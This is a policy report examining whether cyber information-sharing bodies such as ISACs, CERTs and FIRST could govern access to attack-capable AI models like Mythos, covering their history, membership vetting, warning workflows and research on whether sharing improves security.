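# Cyber information-sharing bodies as a model for governing access to offensive AI

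## What information-sharing bodies are and what they might be asked to govern

In April 2026 Anthropic, a US AI developer, had to choose who would be the first to use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. It could help a bank repair its own systems or help a thief break into them. Anthropic kept the model off general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement, lists twelve founding organizations, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software.

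Companies and governments long ago set up organizations to warn each other about cyberattacks, and many industries and countries now have one. These organizations already know many of the people who would use a model like Mythos for defense, so they could perhaps help decide who gets access, though how much of that decision they could take on is an open question.

Choosing who gets access has become harder since April. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Checking a few hundred thousand applicants, many of them small, is much harder than checking fifty well-known companies, and an AI developer has no particular reason to know which water utilities have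 staff who could use the results.

The first list also had gaps. Makers of operational technology, the control equipment inside water plants and power grids, complained in private meetings that Anthropic had passed them over. One person familiar with those meetings said the people drawing up the list "weren't thinking in those terms," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, did not have the model either, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, although the National Security Agency did. Organizations that wanted access spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

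A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through it. Mythos found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine by connecting to it. Attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities in the same way. An attacker then writes an exploit, while a defender writes a repair, called a patch, and may also write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. People in the field call this overlap dual use, and it is why a developer cannot remove a model's harmful cyber skills without also removing useful ones. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, including harmless work, but that vetted professionals can get past the block through a trusted-access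 program.

### Three kinds of body

Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and sorted American sharing arrangements into at least seven types. Three kinds of organization matter most for governing access to offensive AI.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a member organization that collects and circulates threat information within one sector. The IT industry's center, IT-ISAC, has more than 100 member companies. Its brochure, *The Value of an Industry Information Sharing Forum*, describes its services. Members get a daily report on the previous 24 hours' incidents. A platform also supplies thousands of indicators, which a member's own software can load automatically. Indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file.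 Analysts talk in a members' chat channel and meet once a week. In one example, a member gets a threatening email that looks like ransomware, and the staff ask around, find that another organization received much the same message, and conclude that it is a hoax. The brochure is meant to recruit members, so it describes the center working as its staff would like, but the services themselves are ordinary.

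A computer emergency response team (CERT), which some call a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), handles incidents and warns the people they affect. Many serve a whole country. Their routine public work is publishing bulletins. On August 25, 2026, for example, Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, published *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a short notice about Mythos Preview's successor. Less visibly, the teams help people who are under attack work out what happened.

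Threat-intelligence exchanges are platforms or communities through which organizations share data about attacks. Sedenberg and Dempsey class one example, Facebook's ThreatExchange, as a peer arrangement between companies, with closed membership, an expectation that members contribute data as well as receive it, and a contract governing how they may use it. Members receive indicators, often sent directly from one company's software to another's.

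The kinds overlap a good deal. IT-ISAC's indicator platform is an exchange in all but name, and ISACs themselves join government sharing programs.

### Where they came from

The first CERT was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program named after the Cornell graduate student who wrote it. The worm got loose on the forerunner of the internet on November 2, 1988, and infected around 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do You Know What the Morris Worm Is* (2024). Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* reports that the network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the US defense research agency DARPA, coordinated the response more or less by hand. Six days after the outbreak they recommended a permanent team,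 and the first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14.

Its founders assumed from the start that there would be many such teams. FIRST, a forum to coordinate them, was formed in 1990, and Communications of the ACM later reported that it had 313 member teams in 68 countries. Scherlis thought it was good to have many teams, saying of a single team for everybody that "nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

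ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton signed in May 1998 to protect the systems the economy depends on. In the public white paper (Clinton Administration, 1998), the administration told officials to "strongly encourage" industry to create one information sharing and analysis center. The center would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive information, and pass the rest to industry and government. It would also pass government warnings to industry. Industry would decide the center's design, and the federal government would help start it. The administration suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model and wanted the center to have "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions." It gave the policing to a new National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI.

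Each industry sector built its own information-sharing center. In January 2001, 19 technology companies announced the fourth, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001), and by 2018 Sedenberg and Dempsey counted more than 20. In May 2026, eight US communications firms, including AT&T and Comcast, formed another, the C2 ISAC, to share cyber threat information, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

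This history matters for AI access because the resulting network has no central body. A hospital and a bank belong to different bodies with different staff and standards, but a model like Mythos finds flaws in operating systems and browsers that both of them run. Kate Charlet, a policy director at Google, said at a June 2026 panel that AI threats hit every sector at once, so coordination on AI should complement the sector centers and not replace them (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026).

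### Warning about a danger and controlling a tool

These bodies mostly warn people about dangers. For example, Health-ISAC, the health sector's center, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics sent out a bulletin warning that Mythos could have an outsized impact on health care in the wrong hands, as TechTarget's *Health-ISAC* reported. Health-ISAC had no say in who got access to the model.

Controlling access to a tool is a different job from sharing information, because admitting the wrong person can do more harm. If an ISAC admits an impostor, the impostor can read the warnings, learn which internet addresses defenders are blocking, and switch to others. That is a real but limited loss. If the body gives the same impostor access to Mythos, the impostor can start producing attacks that nobody has seen before. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch how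 people use it and cut them off, whereas nobody can recall a warning sent to a large membership. (The financial sector's ISAC had 7,000 members by October 2017.) A bad admission to a model therefore does more damage per day, but it may not last as long if somebody notices.

The incentives for sharing warnings and restricting tools also differ. A warning does more good the more defenders receive it, so a sharing body has reason to admit members widely and send warnings quickly. Restricting a tool only works if someone is willing to refuse access, and in a sector body the applicant refused may be a paying member or a paying member's competitor.

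The line between information and tool blurs in places. Details of an unpatched vulnerability are information, but they give a skilled person most of what an attack requires. Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that when Mythos reports a vulnerability, it includes the exploit code. He said one company in the first rollout had gone from 50 exploitable new flaws two years earlier to 40 a day. A body that circulated such findings would be giving its members something much closer to the tool than to a warning about it.

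### Three roles

A sector body could take part in access decisions in three ways, and they ask very different things of it.

A sharing body could vouch for its members by confirming to a developer that an applicant is the utility or hospital it claims to be, and perhaps that it has staff who can handle what the model finds. The developer would still decide who gets access and cut off users who misbehaved. Of the three roles, this is the closest to what sharing bodies already do, since most of them check who is joining, some much more strictly than others.

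An information-sharing body could run a model on its members' behalf. Its own staff would have access to the model, scan each member's systems and send back a list of what to fix first, so a county with a single IT employee would never have to use it. But the body would accumulate information about unpatched flaws across an entire sector, making it a very attractive target for spy agencies.

Alternatively, the body could decide who gets access to offensive AI. It would then have to write the criteria, rank applicants, refuse some and expel anyone who broke the rules. Developers would have to accept its decisions, or a government would have to require them to.

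One current case is close to the first role. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves thousands of American public bodies, from school districts to public hospitals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with it in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to OpenAI's cyber models, along with training and hands-on help. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that houses MS-ISAC, announced the pilot the same day and said the participating organizations would use OpenAI's technology themselves, so MS-ISAC is not running the models for them. Neither partner specified who picks the participants, which determines MS-ISAC's role. It is vouching for organizations if it nominates them for OpenAI to approve, but deciding who gets access if its choice is final.

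### Why the idea attracts people

The simplest reason to use these bodies is that they already exist. Restricting a model only delays wider access to similar capabilities, perhaps not for long. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Differential access is their term for shaping who can use such models so that defenders get ahead of attackers. Founding a new institution and earning an industry's trust could easily take longer than these estimates.

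Sector bodies also know things that AI developers don't. Water and power operators often cannot take equipment offline to patch it, and much of that equipment is old and under a vendor's control, so somebody has to know which findings justify a shutdown. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that no single company can see the full range of technology in use across critical sectors, so leaving access to each developer's private judgment will leave whole sectors exposed. Comcast has an interest in this argument because it wants early access for operators like itself, but complaints from operational technology firms largely fit it. The four propose federal advisory committees, the agencies responsible for each sector, and the industry councils that represent sectors in Washington as conveners. Participants would use existing information-sharing arrangements to coordinate with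 each other, which is a much smaller role than deciding who gets access.

An ISAC is also separate from the government. Companies are wary of showing their weaknesses to an agency that might fine or investigate them, and in June 2026 they saw how bluntly a government could restrict access, when the US used export controls to impose what Defense One (2026) described as an effective ban on Mythos 5 and a sister model. Foreign governments also worry about depending on a few American firms. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) advises them to learn from how the cybersecurity industry builds public-private groups for sharing information about risks. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an "independent, third-party body" might eventually be the best home for the work. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, the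 developers' own association, asks for existing sharing channels to be strengthened.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the federal government should lead, because it has classified intelligence about who is attacking what and understands which systems its own missions depend on, advantages no ISAC can match. Under the 1998 design, a center has no regulatory or police mission, so companies can talk to it freely, but it also has no power of its own to punish a member who misuses what it receives. That weakness is tolerable when the center only shares warnings. A body that vouched for the users of an attack-capable model would need the developer to punish misuse, and a body that decided who got access would need some of that power itself.

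## How members are admitted and information moves

A sector body can vouch only for what it knows about its members, and it learns most of that when they join.

### Getting in

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, has members in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia. Its *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Its membership page also lists fintech companies and suppliers of back-office systems as eligible. Security vendors can join but can't use the members' chat or the alert platform. Regulators are excluded, except for specifically authorized staff, such as those who protect the regulator's own network. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and supervisors.

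FS-ISAC vets every applicant, but its rules don't specify what staff check. This probably matters little for a bank, because a government has already licensed it and an impostor would have to pose as a bank listed on a public register. It matters more for a supplier that holds no license.

In the electricity sector, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) keeps its own register of companies and sets and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. It also runs the sector's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, which it keeps organizationally separate from its enforcement work. *RF encourages registered entities to join the E-ISAC for grid security information*, a notice from NERC's regional partner ReliabilityFirst, is addressed to companies already on the register, so NERC knows who they are before they apply. E-ISAC had about 1,800 members, made up of electricity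 companies and partners, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024). Suppliers join through a separate vendor program, which Microsoft entered in 2025, according to NERC's *Microsoft Joins E-ISAC Vendor Affiliate Program Strengthening Grid Security Through Industry Collaboration*.

EU law sets the membership of the CSIRTs Network, which links the national response teams of the European Union. Under *Article 10, NIS 2 Directive* (2022), each government designates a team and notifies the European Commission of its choice. The team then has a seat, and the other members can't vote it down. The EU institutions' own response team also has a seat, and the Commission attends as an observer, according to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Cooperation at Union and international level*. Members can be sure of a team's identity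 because a government has named it, but the network has no say over how good the team is.

FIRST, the worldwide forum of response teams, examines applicants most closely and relies on existing members to do it. By January 2026 it had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Under its published process (FIRST, 2023), an applicant must find two member teams to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the applicant's parent organization. The applicant rates the maturity of its own operation on a standard questionnaire and must reach a set level on 11 items. Six of these concern its organization, such as its mandate, whom it serves and its authority over them. The main sponsor then makes a site visit, which takes about a day.

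After the visit, both sponsors write letters of support. FIRST's staff and a membership committee check the file, the other members get about two weeks to raise objections, and the board votes. FIRST estimates that the whole process takes seven months.

Sponsorship is appealing because a sponsor presumably risks some of its own reputation if the newcomer turns out badly. But FIRST advises applicants to approach teams they have already worked with, so the sponsor inspecting an applicant will often be on friendly terms with it, and the visit can take place by video. In FIRST (2020), a guide to these visits, one purpose is to make sure that the applicant will protect what FIRST shares with it. Yet under the 2023 process, assessing the applicant's security and discussing the code of ethics are optional for the sponsor, though FIRST strongly encourages both.

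### Contracts, fees and control

FS-ISAC binds its members by contract. A firm signs a membership agreement that incorporates the operating rules and a software license. The firm names a primary contact, who decides which employees get accounts and must report at once when an account holder leaves. Under FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement*, the firm is liable for everything its users do with the platform, with or without permission. A firm that violates the terms can lose its access and the fees it has paid.

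Those fees depend on a firm's industry and on its size, which FS-ISAC measures by assets, revenue or assets under management. FS-ISAC's 2025 chart has nine tiers. A firm in the lowest tier gets one login for the alert platform, a firm in the middle gets 25, and the largest firms get unlimited logins. The two lowest tiers can't get the automated feeds of indicators, the next three pay extra for them, and the top four get them with their dues. US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can also choose to receive only critical warnings, without using the platforms. So an FS-ISAC member can be a global bank with many analysts or a credit union with one login, which matters to an AI developer that treats membership as a sign of competence.

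The other bodies get their money differently. According to an old flyer, FIRST charged a flat fee of $2,000 a year, plus $800 to apply. The CSIRTs network relies on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for its secretariat and tools. E-ISAC is part of NERC, where companies and other members from 12 industry sectors elect a committee. According to NERC, that committee elects the independent trustees and advises on budgets and funding, so utilities influence the center mostly indirectly.

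FS-ISAC's board can change the rules, and regional committees of members set the sector's threat level. Members can nominate themselves for these committees, but FS-ISAC considers how much they have shared. FIRST's members have a more direct say, since their representatives vote at the annual meeting and comment on new applications, according to FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*.

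One FS-ISAC rule could hinder passing on AI access. To stay within antitrust law, staff and members may not use its forums to recommend that members jointly adopt or boycott any company's product. A center could probably still tell its members that a developer's program exists, but urging them all to sign up with one developer looks much closer to what the rule forbids.

### One warning, step by step

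Information-sharing bodies ask for different kinds of reports depending on the sector. E-ISAC (2026) asks utilities to report gunfire, drones and cut wires as well as hacking. The path of an ordinary cyber warning is easiest to trace at FS-ISAC, because its rules describe each stage, though they set no time limits.

Suppose a member bank finds that several employees received an email disguised as a payroll notice. One opened the attachment, which installed a program that began contacting an outside server.

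Reporting is voluntary, so the bank first has to decide whether to report this. The decision may well take longer than anything that follows, because the people making it are also cleaning up the attack and may want to ask a lawyer. The bank also chooses what to share. It will probably give the server's address and the file's fingerprint, but it might not want to mention how far the attacker got.

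The bank then picks a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, a set of colors that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. In FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* there are four:

- RED is for a named audience only, and nobody in that audience may pass it on.
- AMBER is for people in the recipient's own organization who need to know, and for service providers under a duty of confidentiality.
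- GREEN is for peers, trusted government bodies and partners in other critical sectors, but not for public channels.
- WHITE is for anyone, subject to copyright.

If the bank forgets to choose a label, the warning counts as AMBER. This default is cautious, but it means a bank in a hurry may stop others from warning a hospital.

When the report arrives through the alert platform, software confirms who sent it, pulls out the indicators and checks them against commercial databases and earlier reports. If the bank emails the report instead, FS-ISAC's staff do this by hand. An analyst assesses every submission before it becomes an alert, which adds delay but catches mistakes, such as a harmless address the bank listed by accident. The indicators go through intact, but the wording of the phishing email and the reason an employee fell for it are lost unless somebody writes them up.

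FS-ISAC removes a reporting bank's name unless the bank agrees to be named, and it gives nothing to its government partners without the bank's explicit permission. This makes many firms willing to report, but a recipient can't tell whether the victim was a bank like itself and would have to send any questions through FS-ISAC's staff.

The alert then goes to set groups of members, which FS-ISAC can restrict by tier, region or interest. An analyst at another bank logs in, reads the alert, blocks the server's address, and searches the bank's records for past connections to it. At a firm with a single login, this waits until the person who holds it is at work. Blocking the server doesn't help if the attackers have already moved to another one.

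Other centers balance speed, detail and anonymity differently. ENISA's 2017 study *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)* drew on interviews with experts and covered 17 EU countries. Most centers validated information before passing it on. Those that did not usually ran a mailing list, which is quicker but not anonymous, because everyone could see who had sent what. Many also had "circles of trust", in which all members received the basic technical facts and a small group, usually the management team, received more. The experts thought that face-to-face meetings worked best, but these typically took place two to four times a year. A full account of an attack may therefore reach only a few people, and only after a delay.

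### Automated exchange

Copying addresses from alerts into a firewall by hand is slow, so the larger members let software do it. Two standards make this possible. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information) is a protocol for sending those descriptions. *Building a National Cyber Information-Sharing Ecosystem* (Bakis and Wang, 2017) describes the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program as using the two together.

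A STIX record is a small structured file. For the payroll attack, one record might hold the server's address as a pattern to look for and the date the warning takes effect. Another could describe the malicious program, and a link between the two would mark the address as a sign of that program. A record can also carry its TLP color. A TAXII server holds collections of these records. A member's software logs in at intervals, fetches any new records and passes them to the firewall.

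MISP, the Malware Information Sharing Platform, does a similar job but is a complete program that an organization can install. A user creates an "event" for the payroll attack and lists the server, the file and the sender's address under it. Organizations can synchronize their installations, so an event entered in one appears in the others. ENISA found MISP among the most common tools in European centers, and Spain's national sharing scheme followed its example. FS-ISAC offers both kinds of feed, each with its own credentials, and closes accounts unused for 90 days.

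Automation removes the wait at the receiving bank, but it doesn't shorten the time the first bank spends deciding whether to report or the time an analyst spends on the report. It also strips more out of the warning, because a firewall can use the address but not an explanation of the attack. A bank that wants to train its employees to recognize fake payroll notices still needs the alert that a person wrote.

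### European and American centers

The American centers are mostly older and larger than the European ones. *The landscape of European ISACs in 2023*, a study by Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska from the Polish research institute NASK, surveyed ten centers that work across borders in Europe. Eight had fewer than 50 members, the smallest having nine, and the other two had 116 and 809. The centers with the most members were mainly those also active in the United States.

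Five of the ten described themselves as nonprofit organizations and five as informal associations. Only five employed staff. All ten admitted members by sector, five also required members to be a particular kind of organization, and one asked for the support of an existing member, much as FIRST does. None had a rule about members' size. The survey gives only a rough picture because it relied on ten organizations' descriptions of themselves and left out centers that work within one country. The centers are hard to count overall because Europe has no public register of them. The United States had 26 at the time, and their national council lists them on its website.

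ENISA thought the difference in state involvement was partly cultural, because Americans expect business to look after itself while Europeans expect the state to help. The help is usually practical. In the Netherlands, the national cybersecurity center acts as secretary for many sector groups, and in Finland and Belgium the national centers facilitate several groups each. ENISA also found that governments sometimes pay, and Norway's government funded a center for about 400 health care organizations. Even so, companies generally chair the groups, and regulators seldom belong.

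None of the ten centers in the NASK survey received state funding, and nearly all depended on members' fees, some of them voluntary. European governments seem to give their sector groups rooms, secretaries and expert staff more often than money. Many American centers, by contrast, are private nonprofits funded by fees, federal grants or both, according to Bakis and Wang. The US government also takes part in exchanging information. Utilities that serve 75 percent of American electricity customers exchange detailed security data with E-ISAC, the Department of Energy and one of its laboratories, according to HSToday.

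Analysis was the weakest part of the European centers in 2017. Many of the experts told ENISA that most centers had nobody whose job was to analyze what members sent in, and that members did the work outside their normal hours. A center like that could confirm that an applicant belongs to its sector, but it would struggle to run a powerful AI model for its members, because somebody has to check what the model finds.

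Lithuania's forum admits individual experts rather than organizations, and they stay in the network when they change jobs. This suits a community built on personal trust, but an AI developer that relied on such a group to vouch for its members would learn about the person, who could later work for any employer.

### What a body knows after admission

FS-ISAC has a list of firms it has vetted, a named person at each who is responsible for its accounts, and a contract under which it can end a firm's access. A firm that leaves must still respect the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels on the information it received. An AI developer could use all this to check whether an applicant is really a bank.

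FS-ISAC knows much less about how members handle the information they receive, and its rules give it no right to audit them. It can cancel a login when it notices suspicious access on its own platform, but it relies on members to report stolen or misused credentials. If an employee forwards an AMBER warning to a friend at another company, FS-ISAC will probably hear of it only if somebody complains. FIRST sends a visitor before it admits a team. After that, the team's routine duty under the 2023 process is to review its own details once a year.

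The gap matters more as the material becomes more dangerous, and some of it is dangerous already. FS-ISAC invites members to submit non-public flaws and methods of exploiting them. An unlabeled exploit method gets the same AMBER default as the address of a server that sends fake payroll notices. The sender can narrow the audience by choosing RED, but nobody checks how the recipients store the file.

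Skilled members notice or suspect when others are careless. Bakis and Wang studied the Advanced Cyber Security Center in Massachusetts, a regional group of companies, universities and government bodies. Some key members lost trust in the center because they thought less skilled members might let shared information leak through poor security. After more than five years of operation, the center had still not fixed the problem.

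## Whether sharing improves security

The number of warnings a sharing body sends is the easiest thing to report about it, but only a very indirect measure of whether banks avoid losses.

In the payroll email example, FS-ISAC sending the alert is activity, which anyone with its records can count. The alert's quality depends on whether it gives the right address, whether other members already have that address, and whether it arrives while the attackers are still using it. Use means that another bank blocks the address or searches its own records for it. The outcome members want is fewer or less costly break-ins. Each level depends on the one before but doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a correct and timely warning doesn't help a bank if the only person there with a login is on vacation.

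Auditors have counted messages for years and a few academic teams have tested quality, but very little research has examined whether sharing improves security. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) described research on the effectiveness of large data-sharing arrangements as "extremely sparse."

### Counting messages

The best-documented activity figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a US government program that uses the STIX and TAXII standards. The Department of Homeland Security started it in 2016, and the department's agency CISA runs it. Joining is free. A participant's software sends indicators to CISA, which removes the sender's name and passes them on to the other participants in real time. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, required a system like this and gave legal protection to companies that share. It also required the inspectors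 general of seven agencies, who are the agencies' internal auditors, to report to Congress on the results every two years.

The counts below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). They include a smaller category called defensive measures, such as rules for detecting particular attacks.

| Year | Direct participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
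|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

An audit published in September 2024 covered the collapse in 2021 and 2022. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the auditors blamed weak outreach, and CISA partly blamed the loss of a federal partner that had contributed about 9 million indicators. When that partner stopped sharing, the collection for federal agencies shrank by 99 percent. The Record reported that the auditors also criticized CISA over missing information on the program's funding.

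One organization also accounted for most of the recovery in 2024. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and passed on its customers' indicators, which made up 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal one. The 2024 total adds the collections together and probably counts most of these indicators twice, since both shares come to about 4.4 million and the company very likely put the same indicators into both. Without that company, the total would be roughly 1.5 million, up from about 1 million the year before. In four years the total went from 12 million to under 1 million and back above 10 million, mostly because two organizations joined or left.

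IT-ISAC's *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025) (CISA here is the law, not the agency) answers this criticism by arguing that the count of participants badly understates the program's reach. ISACs and security vendors pass the feed on to thousands of companies that don't appear in the table. This is probably right, but it leaves open how many of those companies use the feed. IT-ISAC also thinks that AIS did its main job early. In 2015 analysts were still copying indicators out of spreadsheets by hand, and AIS helped to prove that software could exchange them. Security teams now have more indicators than they can use and want the ones that concern their own industry. IT-ISAC was urging Congress to renew the law, so it had a stake in a favorable verdict, but it chose a demanding test of success, which is whether shared information helps others reduce their risk rather than how many indicators are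 shared.

Sharing more indicators doesn't necessarily mean that departments receive more, either. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) collected figures from each department. Between 2023 and 2024, the AIS total rose almost tenfold, while the Department of Energy's intake rose by about half, to 274,972, and the Justice Department's fell by a third, to 123,172. The Commerce Department received indicators but didn't count them.

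CISA spends about $1 million a month on AIS, or about $114,000 a year for each direct participant. The cost per company is much lower if IT-ISAC is right about how many companies AIS reaches.

### Whether the warnings are any good

AIS had quality problems even as participation and volume rose in 2019 and 2020. DHS auditors who reviewed those years concluded that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats," according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA made only limited progress on quality, according to the summary of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing*.

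Some recipients stopped using the feed. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) found that the security center that monitors the US Treasury's own networks chose not to use AIS in 2023 and 2024. Its staff had tried an earlier version and said the new one still delivered many indicators that nobody could act on, so they got the government's indicators through an outside aggregator instead. They also complained that partners forwarded reports from trusted third parties without checking them, and that some of these turned out to involve no threat. According to the joint report, the center also said that information from CISA had reached it weeks or months after the attackers were active. CISA has tried to help by scoring each indicator so that recipients can filter out the doubtful ones.

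The inspectors general still concluded that agencies generally shared information in a timely and adequate way, but that conclusion depends a good deal on the definitions. The joint report defines sharing as timely if it happens in real time or as quickly as operationally possible, so an agency that immediately forwards a stale report meets the definition. The samples were also small. DHS auditors examined 34 unclassified indicators from two years in which AIS handled more than 11 million.

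Academic researchers have measured quality more directly. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious-file fingerprints between December 2017 and July 2018. Some came from members of Facebook's ThreatExchange, some were free public blocklists, and many came from a paid service that combines more than a hundred sources. The team defined several measures that a buyer could compute:

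- Exclusive contribution is the share of a feed's indicators that no other feed contains. For a feed $A$ and the other feeds $B$, it is $|A \setminus \bigcup B| / |A|$.
- Coverage is the share of all the indicators that ought to be in a feed that the feed actually contains.
- Accuracy is the share of a feed's indicators that really belong there.
- Latency is how long after its first appearance anywhere an indicator turns up in the feed.

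The feeds overlapped very little. In four of the six categories of address, including spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), more than 97 percent of the addresses appeared in only one feed. On its own, this could be a reason to share, because if every organization sees a different part of the problem, pooling what they see should help a lot.

The researchers checked how many attackers the feeds covered when combined. This is usually impossible because nobody has a complete list of attackers, but it can partly be done for scanning, in which a computer tries huge numbers of addresses in search of weak machines. The researchers used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that contacts many of them in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. Over three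 months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses and covered under 2 percent of those the telescope recorded. For scanners that probed more than 10,000 addresses, coverage was only about 10 percent.

Scanning is crude and indiscriminate, so a feed that misses most scanners could still be better at identifying attackers who target banks. Nobody can run the same test on targeted attacks, though, because network telescopes don't detect them.

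The feeds also contained mistakes. Thirty-three of the 47 listed at least one address that no traffic could have reached at the time, though some spam feeds may do this on purpose. Twenty-one listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that blocked every address on such a list could cut off its own staff's access to those sites. For most of the scanning feeds, the median delay behind the telescope was one to three days. Bigger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate, and data from 2016 had given similar results.

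Paying more doesn't seem to solve the coverage problem. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Vendors don't let researchers publish their data, so one of the team did the analysis as an intern at a customer. Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 hacking groups, but only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for those groups, depending on indicator type, appeared in both feeds. When an indicator appeared in both, the slower vendor had it about a month later on average. The team chose assumptions that favored finding overlap, such as treating every indicator as valid for 360 days.

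Such a low overlap is worrying because it suggests that each vendor sees little of a group's activity. If each vendor saw an independent random sample of that activity, the share of one vendor's indicators that the other also had would roughly estimate how much of the total the other saw. An overlap of 3 percent would then mean that each vendor sees about 3 percent of what the group does. This estimate is too low if the vendors look in different places, which they probably do because they have different customers. But even if the true figure were several times higher, a customer who bought both very expensive subscriptions would still miss most of the activity.

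### Whether anyone acts on them

Information about use is harder to get, partly because few recipients answer surveys. DHS auditors asked 135 AIS participants what they thought of the program, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. The private participants the auditors interviewed said AIS was useful and effective. This is weak support, because the people who answer an auditor's questions about a feed are presumably also those who look at it.

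The auditors' legal instructions do little to help answer whether sharing improves security. A separate Treasury office shares warnings with the financial sector. The auditors read all 118 bulletins it sent in 2023 and 2024 and checked whether they contained personal data, were labeled correctly and went out promptly. The law doesn't require them to find out whether any bank acted on a bulletin. They did record one example of the delay between two offices of the same department, in which the security center finished a warning on December 30, 2024, and the financial sector got it on January 3.

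Operators themselves appear to know little about how shared information is used. Justice Department officials don't track how often it helps to prosecute anyone, and senior prosecutors couldn't recall a case in which it had served as evidence. This doesn't count much against sharing, which exists mainly to stop attacks. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023, but stopped in 2024 because the work cost more than "any assumed successes warranted." Operators rarely weigh costs against benefits and close a channel, and "assumed" suggests that even in this case CISA had no firm count of successes.

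Recipients have practical reasons for ignoring warnings. CISA officials told the auditors that some security devices have too little storage to load every indicator, so organizations want only those likely to be relevant to them and avoid feeds that are not sorted by sector.

Alongside the vendor comparison, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals whose organizations paid for threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan. These buyers cared most about saving their analysts' time. They preferred small, carefully edited feeds and worried little about what those feeds missed. They also used the intelligence for many purposes other than blocking addresses, including understanding which groups might attack them, advising managers, training staff and searching their own networks for intruders. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the interviews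 do show that a study that measures only coverage can miss much of what buyers pay for.

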